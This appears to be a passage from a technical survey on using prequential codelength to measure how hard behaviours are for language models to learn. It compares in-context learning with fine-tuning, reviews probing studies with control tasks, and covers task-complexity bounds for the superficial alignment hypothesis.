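Pretraining on a wide range of text doesn't guarantee a short in-context codelength. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the Mastermind task and a series of examples. It predicted worse than a baseline that used only the label frequencies in the prompt, and far worse than a small Transformer trained on Mastermind.

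Chlon and Huang compare the two methods in a common unit, the bits that a set of examples saves on a new output. If $Q$ is the new output and $Z$ is whatever the learner retains from the examples, either in its activations or in its updated parameters, the expected saving is

$$I(Q;Z) + \text{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss}.$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ contains about the output. The second, which they call prior repair, comes from correcting the starting model's overall distribution of outputs, $p_0$, to match the true one, $P^*_Q$. In the earlier example, coin tosses decided which answer was correct, but the model gave one answer a probability of 0.9. Prior repair is the 0.74 bits per answer that the model saved by switching to 1/2. The decoding loss is how many more bits the model needs than the best possible predictor using $Z$.

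This equation holds for any learner, so we can't use it to predict which of two learners will do better until we measure or bound its terms. In one experiment where Chlon and Huang could calculate the information exactly, a small Transformer fitted linear functions using only the last 8 or 16 examples in its context. Once this window was full, adding more examples brought no further savings. Fine-tuning overtook the 8-example window at 128 examples and the 16-example window at 256. When all the examples fit in the window, in-context learning beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per 16-example test block, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse.

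GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave a different result on passages of Shakespeare. Fine-tuning it on four passages saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more on new passages than putting the same four in context, even though they fit in its context window. Chlon and Huang attribute the difference to prior repair that GPT-2 did not make in context.

Which learner is better can therefore depend on the model, the task and the number of examples. Chlon and Huang warn that when two loss-data curves cross, a researcher needs to compare the losses at a particular dataset size, not the codelengths, to tell which learner is better at that size.

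### Learning rate and calibration

Donoway and colleagues give the learning rate as an example of a setting that affects EDL. A high rate may make early predictions worse but lead to a lower final loss. The table shows two invented runs on the same 100 yes-or-no labels, with all figures in bits.

| Learning rate | Average first-epoch loss | Final test loss | Codelength | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
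| Low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.2 | 70 | 50 |

The low rate gives the shorter codelength, but the high rate produces the better model and an EDL five times as large. If a researcher used the low rate for one behavior and the high rate for another, the difference in EDL could come entirely from the settings.

Learning-rate schedules cause a related problem. Many fine-tuning runs gradually reduce the rate to zero by the last batch, so the rate at the 500th example depends on how many examples follow. The first 1,000 losses of a long run differ from those of a run that stops at 1,000 examples. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, see no obvious way to adapt these schedules to prequential coding, in which new data keep arriving.

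Codelength also depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time averages 0.47 bits per yes-or-no label if it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, but 0.68 bits if it always gives 0.99. Over 1,000 labels, this overconfidence adds about 208 bits, even though the model's answers are the same.

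Bornschein and colleagues correct for miscalibration with one extra parameter that makes all the model's predictions more or less confident. They encode each new batch with the model, use the batch to adjust this parameter, and then train the model on it. Bob can repeat the adjustment and training because he has already decoded the batch's labels. The correction reduced the codelength by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on two other image datasets. On CIFAR-10, combining it with two other changes to the network and its training reduced the codelength by 28 percent, from 32,400 to 23,300 nats.

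Their shortest code for the CIFAR-10 labels was about 31,900 bits. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code, without switching, took 45,300 bits for the same labels with a similar network. Test accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, so most of the 30 percent reduction came from a learning procedure that predicted better before it had seen all the examples.

### Retraining, continuing and switching

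Bornschein and colleagues also compared three ways of updating the network as labels arrive. The first retrains it from random parameters at the start of each block, as Blier and Ollivier did. The second continues training the same network on the enlarged dataset. The third updates the network after every small batch and replays earlier examples, typically making 25 to 100 extra updates on old batches for each new one.

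Updating with replay gave the shortest codelengths for most compute budgets. Retraining from scratch gave shorter ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, when the budget was large. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that this is due to the warm-start problem, in which a network first trained on part of a dataset generalizes less well than one trained on the whole dataset from the start.

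All of these networks started from random parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for pretrained language models. For a pretrained model, the equivalent of retraining from scratch is resetting it to its original parameters before each block. The usual single-pass method neither resets the model nor replays earlier examples, so using the earlier labels better would probably shorten its codelength.

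A learner that starts slowly can also have a longer total codelength well after it has become the better predictor. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates this catch-up phenomenon with two models of the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the character before it, and the other uses the previous two. The simpler model predicts better for the first 100,000 characters, by which point its codelength is about 40,000 bits shorter. The other model predicts better from then on, but its total codelength doesn't catch up until about 310,000 characters.

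The remedy, as with Blier and Ollivier's networks, is to switch between models. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) does this for image classifiers, with a prior that gives a switch after $t$ examples a probability of $1/(t(t+1))$. Specifying a switch after 100 examples then takes about 13 bits, plus a few to name the models. For a pretrained model, Alice and Bob could use in-context predictions for the first examples and switch to a fine-tuned copy once the copy predicts better, but the codelength would no longer describe either method alone. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) similarly notes that the codelengths in earlier work with switching apply to one particular pattern of switches, not to a class of models.

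### Order and random seeds

If the learner is a Bayesian mixture over rules that treat examples independently, the order of the examples doesn't affect the total codelength. Each example's codelength may change, but the probabilities always multiply to the same joint probability. For a neural network, the total can depend on the order, because each update starts from the parameters left by earlier updates. It can also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial values of a new head or adapter.

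Chlon and Huang found that the order of examples had a large effect on a network that reconstructs solid objects from points on their surfaces. After the network received 300 general points, its loss around one small feature of a chair was 4.99 bits per location. Adding a patch of points covering the feature reduced the loss to 0.05 bits, while adding eight patches from elsewhere raised it to 9.06. The relevant patch reduced the loss to 0.015 bits even when it came last, but by then a prequential code would have used many more bits than if the patch had come first.

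When examples are shuffled randomly, the effects of their order average out over many runs. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend either using the same order for the datasets being compared or averaging over several orders. Reshuffling one dataset shows only how much the result varies with order. The researcher has to draw new examples to find out how much the result depends on which ones are in the dataset.

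### Wording and format

A full response usually contains more than the behavior of interest. Suppose the behavior is solving arithmetic problems, and every training reply has the form "The answer is 42". Before fine-tuning, the model would have given just the number, so the first few replies take extra bits to encode the wording. Donoway and colleagues model this as two parts, a format that the learner picks up quickly and a capability that takes longer to learn.

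In this invented example, the wording takes 12 bits in each of the first five replies and none afterward, and the number takes 3 bits in each of the first 50 and none afterward.

| Training examples | EDL per example, full reply | EDL per example, number only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When measured over the full reply, EDL per example falls as the model finishes learning the format, rises when it learns the arithmetic, and falls again because later examples add nothing. After 25 examples, the total EDL is 60 bits even though the model's arithmetic hasn't improved. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer tokens, or putting all outputs into a standard format first.

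This advice needs care if a worked solution comes before the answer. The model predicts the answer conditioned on all the correct text before it, so if the reply has already worked out "6 × 7 = 42", the final number adds almost nothing to the codelength and the arithmetic goes uncounted. A behavior such as replying in French has no separate answer tokens, because the wording is the behavior. In that case, it makes more sense to fine-tune a second copy of the model on English replies with the same content and compare the two surpluses.

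### Behaviors that matter only on rare inputs

A model might behave normally except when a certain phrase appears. Such rare exceptions hardly change the average loss. If learning the exception saves 1 bit on each of the 1 percent of inputs that contain the phrase, the average falls by only 0.01 bits per example.

In 1,000 examples, the phrase appears about ten times, so the exception can account for at most about 10 bits of codelength. Chance variation between datasets can easily hide an effect this small. If even the best predictor is right only 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no labels, the codelength of 1,000 labels varies by about 30 bits (one standard deviation) from one dataset to another.

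Rarity doesn't necessarily reduce the information needed to learn the exception. Suppose the learner needs 20 examples that contain the phrase, and a sample of about 2,000 examples is needed to include that many. If the average surplus is 0.01 bits per example over the whole sample, the exception still adds 20 bits to surplus description length (SDL) when the target is the noise floor. If the target is 0.02 bits above the floor, SDL includes none of those 20 bits.

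A researcher can make the phrase more common, for instance by including it in half of the inputs. The learner would then see 20 examples with the phrase after about 40 examples in total. The dataset still needs ordinary inputs, because a learner trained only on inputs with the phrase may adopt the unusual behavior everywhere. The new dataset also has a different distribution from the original, so the test set needs the same mixture as the new dataset, and the researcher should report the losses with and without the phrase separately.

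### What the inputs provide for free

Bob has all the inputs from the start, so the information in them adds nothing to the codelength. If every input includes the instruction "Answer in French", a pretrained model may need almost no bits to switch languages. The codelength then measures how well the model follows the instruction. Questions written in French could have a similar effect, since a reply in French is the natural continuation.

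The choice of inputs can also convey information. In an earlier example, a "yes" that singled out one of 1,024 rules took 10 bits. Now suppose each rule flags messages about a different topic, and the learner initially gives "yes" a probability of 1/2. The first correct "yes" then takes only 1 bit, even if the learner generalizes from it to all messages on that topic. Someone who knew the right topic chose the message, and this choice supplied the other 9 bits.

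Searching for especially helpful examples can also give the learner hidden information. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten examples from a pool of 1,000, so the selection can convey up to 78 bits, which may be more than the labels take to encode. Drawing the inputs at random, without reference to the behavior, prevents this.

Irrelevant content in the inputs can lengthen the code. Bornschein and colleagues combined three handwritten digits into one color image and labeled it with the red digit. Networks given all three color channels eventually predicted the label almost as well as one given only the red channel, but their codelengths were about 300 nats longer. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 of 100,000 examples, before the networks had learned to ignore the other digits. Long prompts full of unrelated text might have a similar effect on a language model,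 especially when it has few examples to learn from.

Duplicate inputs affect EDL differently. Suppose 1,000 inputs with coin-toss labels each appear three times in the training data, and the test set contains more copies of them. A learner that memorizes each label the first time uses about 1,000 bits during training and almost none on the test set, so its EDL is about 1,000 bits even though it can't predict the label of any new input. Bornschein and colleagues note that duplicates don't cause this problem for the plain codelength, because the learner still has to encode each label the first time it appears.

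### A measurement protocol

The following protocol is for comparing two behaviors:

1. **Inputs.** Draw one set of inputs at random and use it for both behaviors. Remove duplicates, and keep a test set with the same mixture of common and rare cases. Leave any instruction that describes the behavior out of the prompt, unless the question is how well the model follows it.
2. **Learner.** Fix the starting model, the method of adaptation, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the rule for when to stop. Blier and Ollivier require an explicit stopping rule, since Bob has to stop training at the same point as Alice. The rule can use a fixed number of updates or the loss on labels that Alice has already sent, but not validation labels that Bob lacks.
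3. **Tuning.** Choose the learning rate on separate data, and try the same number of settings for each behavior. Bornschein and colleagues tried 250 settings for each method on most datasets. Telling Bob which of 250 to use takes about 8 bits, which is negligible for CIFAR-10 but a large share of a 20-bit behavior.
4. **Scoring.** Decide before the main runs which tokens to count and which target losses to use. Record the loss on answers, format and rare inputs separately.
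5. **Repetition.** Run each behavior with several random orders, seeds and samples of examples, using the same ones for both. If codelengths vary by 30 bits between runs, nine independent runs of each behavior still leave a standard error of about 14 bits on the difference. Comparing matched runs reduces this error when the same orders are difficult for both behaviors.
6. **Other learners.** Repeat the comparison with another learning rate and another method of adaptation, such as in-context learning. If the ranking changes, it is a fact about one learner and not about the pretrained model in general.
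7. **Reporting.** Publish the loss-data curves with the codelength, SDL and its target, EDL, examples to threshold and final test loss. Give the spread across runs and all the settings from step 2, so that another researcher can tell whether a difference of 20 bits is larger than the difference between two seeds.

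## Evidence from probes on frozen representations

Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on a frozen model's representations, and have usually judged them by accuracy. If a probe could label words by part of speech, they took this as evidence that the representations encoded parts of speech. But probes were almost as accurate on random labels, which led researchers to start using codelength in probing.

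### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word, or word type, a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. They call this a control task. No rule connects the words with their tags, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag and can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data.

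The probes were trained on layer 1 of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-checked grammatical labels. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
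| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger network raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Much of a probe's high accuracy on real tags could therefore come from its capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang recommend looking for probes that are both accurate and selective, but these are hard to find. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably help, and the hidden layer that worked was far smaller than the ones researchers normally used.

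Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's layer 1 were slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 may be more accurate because they can more easily recognize the word itself.

### Voita and Titov's experiment

Voita and Titov kept the same data and control task but measured how many bits it took to send the tags. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training set, divided into eleven blocks, had 39,832 sentences with about 950,000 tagged words. They also computed a variational codelength, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's parameters. Codelengths below are in thousands of bits (kbits).

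| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags (%) | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Accuracy, control task (%) | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Online codelength, real tags | 173 | 96 | 115 |
| Online codelength, control task | 302 | 515 | 717 |
| Variational codelength, real tags | 163 | 85 | 103 |
| Variational codelength, control task | 267 | 470 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because layer 0 represents each word without its context. A random tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of "love" depends on whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. By accuracy, layer 0 seems to encode the random tags better, but the real tags have a shorter online codelength, at 173 kbits compared with 302 for the random ones.

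The codelength is longer for random tags because the probe learns them slowly. Even a perfect memorizer would need several bits for the tag of each new word, since nothing in the earlier examples predicts it. Real tags follow patterns that carry over to new words. At layer 1, real tags took about 0.10 bits each and random tags about 0.54, compared with 5.5 bits under a uniform code. The first block, which has to use the uniform code, adds only about 5 kbits to either total.

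Voita and Titov split each codelength into a data part and a model part. For the online code, they calculated the model part by subtracting the final probe's loss from the total codelength. The model part was much larger for the control task than for the real one. The split also matters for comparing layers, because some of the 77-kbit difference between layers 0 and 1 on the real tags must come from ambiguity that no probe could resolve from the word alone, not from difficulty in learning.

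The variational method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 neurons in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a suitably small probe, but variational training produced a small one without that search.

### Probe sizes and random seeds

To test whether the results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with one or two hidden layers and five widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of these ten probes were more accurate on the control task, and the two narrowest were more accurate on the real task. The codelength was always longer for the control task, and the order of the layers was the same in every setting.

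Voita and Titov's conclusion that codelength is stable across settings holds for the real tags, whose online codelength at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kbits. It does not hold for the control task, whose codelength at the same layer ranged from 477 to 790 kbits because narrow probes are worse at memorizing its random tags. The random tags took more bits than the real ones in every setting, but the ratio varied from about five with the widest probes to almost nine with the narrowest.

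They also tried five random seeds. With one seed, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 on the real tags (97.48 against 97.31 percent), and with another, layer 2 was more accurate (97.48 against 97.38 percent). The codelengths of the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds.

### Randomly initialized models

Accuracy had also differed little between trained models and models with random parameters. Voita and Titov therefore replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and compared the two versions on seven tasks. This experiment used different data and a different probe, so its codelengths aren't comparable with the ones above. The table shows results for layer 1 of each version, with layer 0 for reference.

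| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Online codelength, trained (kbits) | Online codelength, random (kbits) | Online codelength, layer 0 (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical relation between words | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
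| Semantic role (who did what) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

For parts of speech, accuracy differs by about two points between the trained and random layers, but the codelength is 53 percent longer with the random layers. Voita and Titov estimate that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This holds when gain is measured as the increase in the online compression ratio, which is the uniform codelength divided by the measured one. Relative to layer 0, the random layers save about 62 percent as many bits as the trained layers for parts of speech, but about 12 percent as many for types of phrase. Even random layers mix in information from neighboring words, which is a large part of what the probe needs to tag a word.

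### Little data and small probes

Before codelength, researchers made probe accuracy more informative by giving the probe less training data or making it smaller. Voita and Titov argue that both methods indirectly measured the strength of the regularity that connects the representations with the labels. The online code is shorter when the probe learns from little data, and the variational code is shorter when the probe has a short description. Because the two codes gave similar results, Voita and Titov conclude that learning from little data and having a short description reflect the same property.

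In the first experiment, the variational and online codes ranked all six combinations of layer and task in the same order, and the online codelengths were only 6 to 17 percent longer. By contrast, Blier and Ollivier had earlier found variational codes far longer than prequential ones on images. Voita and Titov suspect that the variational method used in that work caused the large gap.

The codes agree less when the differences are small. In the coreference task, the variational code was longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65 kbits). The codes also disagree about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for named entities and for relations between nouns. Both codelengths include the bits for labels that the probe predicts poorly even after training, so they would agree to some extent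 even if their model parts did not.

Hewitt and Liang's results give a more direct reason for doubt. For part-of-speech tagging, less data and smaller hidden layers both raised selectivity while accuracy stayed high. When the probe instead had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a hidden layer of 50 units still worked well, but cutting the training data greatly reduced accuracy. Voita and Titov ran their control experiment only on part-of-speech tagging, where the two approaches happened to agree.

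Theory supports the claim in one direction. The theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* implies that a probe with small regret has a short description, apart from a correction term. But a probe with a short description isn't always easy to learn, since a small network can compute a parity function that ordinary training struggles to find. The theorem also measures description length under a different prior from the one in Voita and Titov's variational code. Learning from little data and learning with a small probe are probably related in most practical cases, but they aren't the same property.

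### The objection from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probing can reveal anything about a representation. They define its aim as estimating the mutual information between representations and labels. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a label such as a part of speech, and $R(S)$ the model's representation of the sentence. The model computes $R(S)$ from $S$ alone, so

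$$I(T; S) \ge I(T; R(S)).$$

If different sentences always have different representations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its representation. The representations from BERT, a language model from 2018, therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text. A perfect probe would measure how predictable the labels are from the sentence, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

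Researchers who want to estimate mutual information should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, because a less accurate one gives a looser lower bound. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a criterion. They ask why probes should avoid memorization, when people also learn vocabulary by memorizing it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48 percent on a control task. This made the probe look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether random labels prevent a representation from helping with the control task.

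Codelength avoids part of this dispute because it counts the bits that memorizing takes instead of forbidding memorization. Voita and Titov reply to the main objection that codelength, unlike mutual information, also measures how easily a probe can extract the information. The comparison with random layers probably illustrates this best. Those layers almost certainly give different sentences different representations too, so they should contain nearly the same information about parts of speech as the trained layers. The difference of 102 kbits then reflects how much harder that information is for the probe to use in the random layers.

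Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show the same effect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same representation in every context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. BERT should contain at least as much information as fastText, but it did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about each tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data and conclude that researchers need a rigorous measure of ease of extraction. They didn't propose one, though they cite Voita and Titov's paper for the idea that better representations should make probes easier to train.

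Codelength measures complexity only relative to a learner. Differences in codelength therefore count against the claim that all representations of a sentence are equivalent, but they don't establish a single correct ranking of those representations.

### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Voita and Titov's experiments used a model that was two years old, and several recent studies apply the method to newer ones. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used online codelength to measure how easily a probe could tell a person's gender from a model's representation of their biography. The study tested BERT and related models on about 396,000 biographies, with randomly initialized versions as a baseline. In the trained models, gender became harder to extract towards the later layers, and in some of those layers it was easier to extract from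 the random versions. It was easiest to extract from the trained models' final layer.

In tests, some debiasing methods reduced gender bias in a model's outputs while making gender easier to extract from its representations. A codelength for gender is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the model behaves.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied the method outside language by probing a small version of Chronos, a time series forecasting model, for the frequency of a simple wave. As a control, they gave each example its own random label and treated any large saving in bits as a sign of memorization. But memorizing such labels saves no bits in a prequential code, so this control can only reveal a mistake such as duplicate examples. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because it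 gives a word the same random label each time it appears, so memorizing the labels does save bits.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies prequential codelength to five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen2.5 family. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same study. The models answered questions, and each question came with a passage that was either irrelevant or contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. An explanation method then scored how much each word of the passage had influenced the answer. A probe had to predict from the five highest scores whether the model had taken its answer from the passage or from memory.

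A good explanation should make this easy to predict, so it should give a short codelength. Sun and colleagues added codelength to an estimate of mutual information because that estimate is prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the best method removed about 20 percent of the uncertainty by the mutual information estimate, while two widely used methods removed about 9 percent. The probe never received the models' internal representations, so these results are about the explanations.

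Codelength hasn't replaced the older measures. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used accuracy and selectivity to probe models as large as Llama-3.1-8B for words and their grammatical forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also used control tasks, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the main layers did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. This control would also be useful with codelength, because a feature that only correlates with the label can produce a short code too.

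### From frozen probes to fine-tuning

Like any prequential codelength, a probe's codelength is an upper bound on the complexity of the labels given the pretrained model. Fine-tuning the whole model gives another upper bound, and either codelength can be shorter. Fine-tuning can change the representations, which stay frozen under a probe, and it can start from the model's existing output layer instead of a new one. But a probe can use whichever layer works best, while fine-tuning has to get the information through to the output.

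A short probe codelength also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical categories may mostly recognize individual words and infer the category from them. Pagani and colleagues note more generally that probing gives only correlational evidence. To look for a causal role, they removed the linear information about frequency from the model's layers and measured how much the frequency of its forecasts changed. An equivalent test for a language model would remove a feature before fine-tuning and check whether the behavior then takes more bits to learn.

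Many behaviors also have no equivalent probing task. A probe might need very few bits to tell French text from English, because the model represents the two so differently. But that codelength measures how easily the probe can recognize French. To measure how many bits it takes to make the model reply in French, researchers have to train the model to produce the replies.

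## How many bits it takes to adapt a language model to a task

*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume et al., 2019) was an early attempt to apply the prequential code to fine-tuned language models. The aim was a score that rewards fast learning. A model that reaches 90 percent accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving arguably learns better than one that needs a million examples to reach 90 percent and levels off at 92 percent, but the slower model ranks higher on final accuracy.

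They fine-tuned BERT and ELMo on SQuAD, a dataset where the model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. To compute the codelength, they split the examples into eight blocks of 10,000 and encoded the first block with a uniform code. They then repeated the experiment with versions of both models already trained on other labeled datasets, including two for question answering. F1 measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

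| Model | Final F1 | Codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT with extra training | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo with extra training | 82.3 | 54.5 |

The extra training hardly changed the final scores, but it cut BERT's codelength by more than two-thirds. Yogatama and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to the output layer. In the original BERT, this layer started with random parameters, and its first predictions were worse than a uniform code. With the extra training, BERT had an F1 of 62.9 before training on any SQuAD examples, so it could encode the first block with its own predictions.

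The absolute codelengths are doubtful, at least on MNLI, a second dataset, which has three possible labels. A uniform code for the first 40,000 MNLI labels takes about 63 kbits, which leaves only 26 of BERT's reported 89 kbits for the other 360,000. When a model's top answer is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding it takes at least 1 bit. BERT could therefore have been wrong on at most about 7 percent of those 360,000 labels, but a BERT that Yogatama and colleagues trained on several tasks at once was wrong on 19 percent.

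### Task complexity and the superficial alignment hypothesis

More recent language models write their answers as text, so they don't need a new output layer for each task. Sometimes a prompt or a few examples are enough to adapt them. Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that training on the 1,000 examples in their LIMA dataset can make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to users' requests, not making it safe.

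Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as a claim about task complexity. They define a task $T$ by a distribution $p$ over inputs and a function $S$ that scores each output. The complexity of reaching performance $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\text{len}(P) : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x,\theta))] \ge \delta\big\}.$$

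One of the tasks is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, where $S$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.9$, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that solves 90 percent of the problems with the model's help. The program can produce any correct solution, whereas Kolmogorov complexity requires it to reproduce a particular text.

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. No algorithm can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues construct programs that perform the tasks and treat their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length.

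### Prompts, compressed examples and stored parameters

The simplest programs contain a prompt. In-context learning puts a few worked examples before each test question, and a variant called URIAL adds an explanation of the task. The program stores the prompt compressed with a code based on the pretrained model's probabilities.

Other programs contain compressed training data. The script decodes each batch and trains on it before decoding the next, as Bob does in the prequential code, but the program contains only enough data to reach a target performance. If the learner needs $N_\delta$ examples to reach performance $\delta$, and the script takes $s$ bits, the length is

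$$\text{len}(P) \approx s + \sum_{i=1}^{N_\delta} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters just before the batch that contains example $i$. The formula includes the cost of inputs as well as outputs. Bob had the inputs from the start, but here the program has to be self-contained, and the paper's appendix counts any data used, with no exception for inputs.

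Suppose a math question takes 150 bits to encode and its worked solution takes another 50. The example adds 50 bits to an ordinary prequential codelength but 200 to the length of this program. The program's length also includes all the bits needed to encode noise, which surplus description length (SDL) subtracts. But counting the inputs prevents someone from passing on hidden information by choosing especially helpful examples, because the program has to include their full text.

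The training data for GSM8K came from MetaMath, an expanded set of 395,000 problems. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, encoding the full set took about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. That is low for a question and a worked solution. A likely reason is that MetaMath contains many rewordings of the same problems, which are easy to predict after training on one version.

Finally, a program can store trained parameters directly, usually as a low-rank adapter at 16 bits per parameter. One variant also learns the rank $r$ and the number of bits per parameter $q$ for each matrix, so an adapter for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs takes $q\,r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ bits. The baseline program stores every parameter of a fully fine-tuned model.

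### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which gives instructions that a script can check, such as a word limit. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the method that best fits each program's length.

| Model and task | Program length (bits) | Score | Likely method |
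|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU | Prompt |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% | Prompt |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million | 78.4% | Compressed training data |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% | All parameters |

The first section describes the translation result. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits, which leaves 288 bits for the translation prompt and 654 for the math prompt. If the model encodes text at about 2 bits per token, the prompts are roughly 140 and 330 tokens long, enough for a few examples.

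The 1.2-million-bit program is about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single ImageNet image. It has room for only 75,000 parameters at 16 bits each. A rank-1 adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, and a model with 32 billion parameters has hundreds of large matrices, so the program more likely contains compressed training data than adapter weights.

Across models and tasks, prompts mostly scored best among the shortest programs, compressed training data among those of middle length, and stored adapters among the longest. A pretrained model can use an instruction or a worked example immediately, whereas one or two training steps on the same text may barely change its predictions. The gains from a longer prompt eventually shrink, and the context window limits its length. Training on more examples can keep improving the model, but each example makes the program longer.

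Stored adapters have a high minimum length. For a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter takes about a million bits. But researchers can train the adapter on the whole dataset, for as many epochs as they like, without adding any bits to the program.

### Slack in the upper bounds

Some of these programs are much longer than necessary. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score with a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), which is about what 3 billion parameters take at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite programs of this size as evidence that strong performance from a pretrained model can require gigabytes. However, the compressed training set takes only about 30 million bits. A program more than 1,600 times shorter could produce the same parameters by decoding the whole training set and repeating the original fine-tuning run exactly. It would take far longer to run,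 but task complexity doesn't depend on running time.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue similarly against an estimate that fine-tuning adds about 1 bit of information per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the fine-tuning data.

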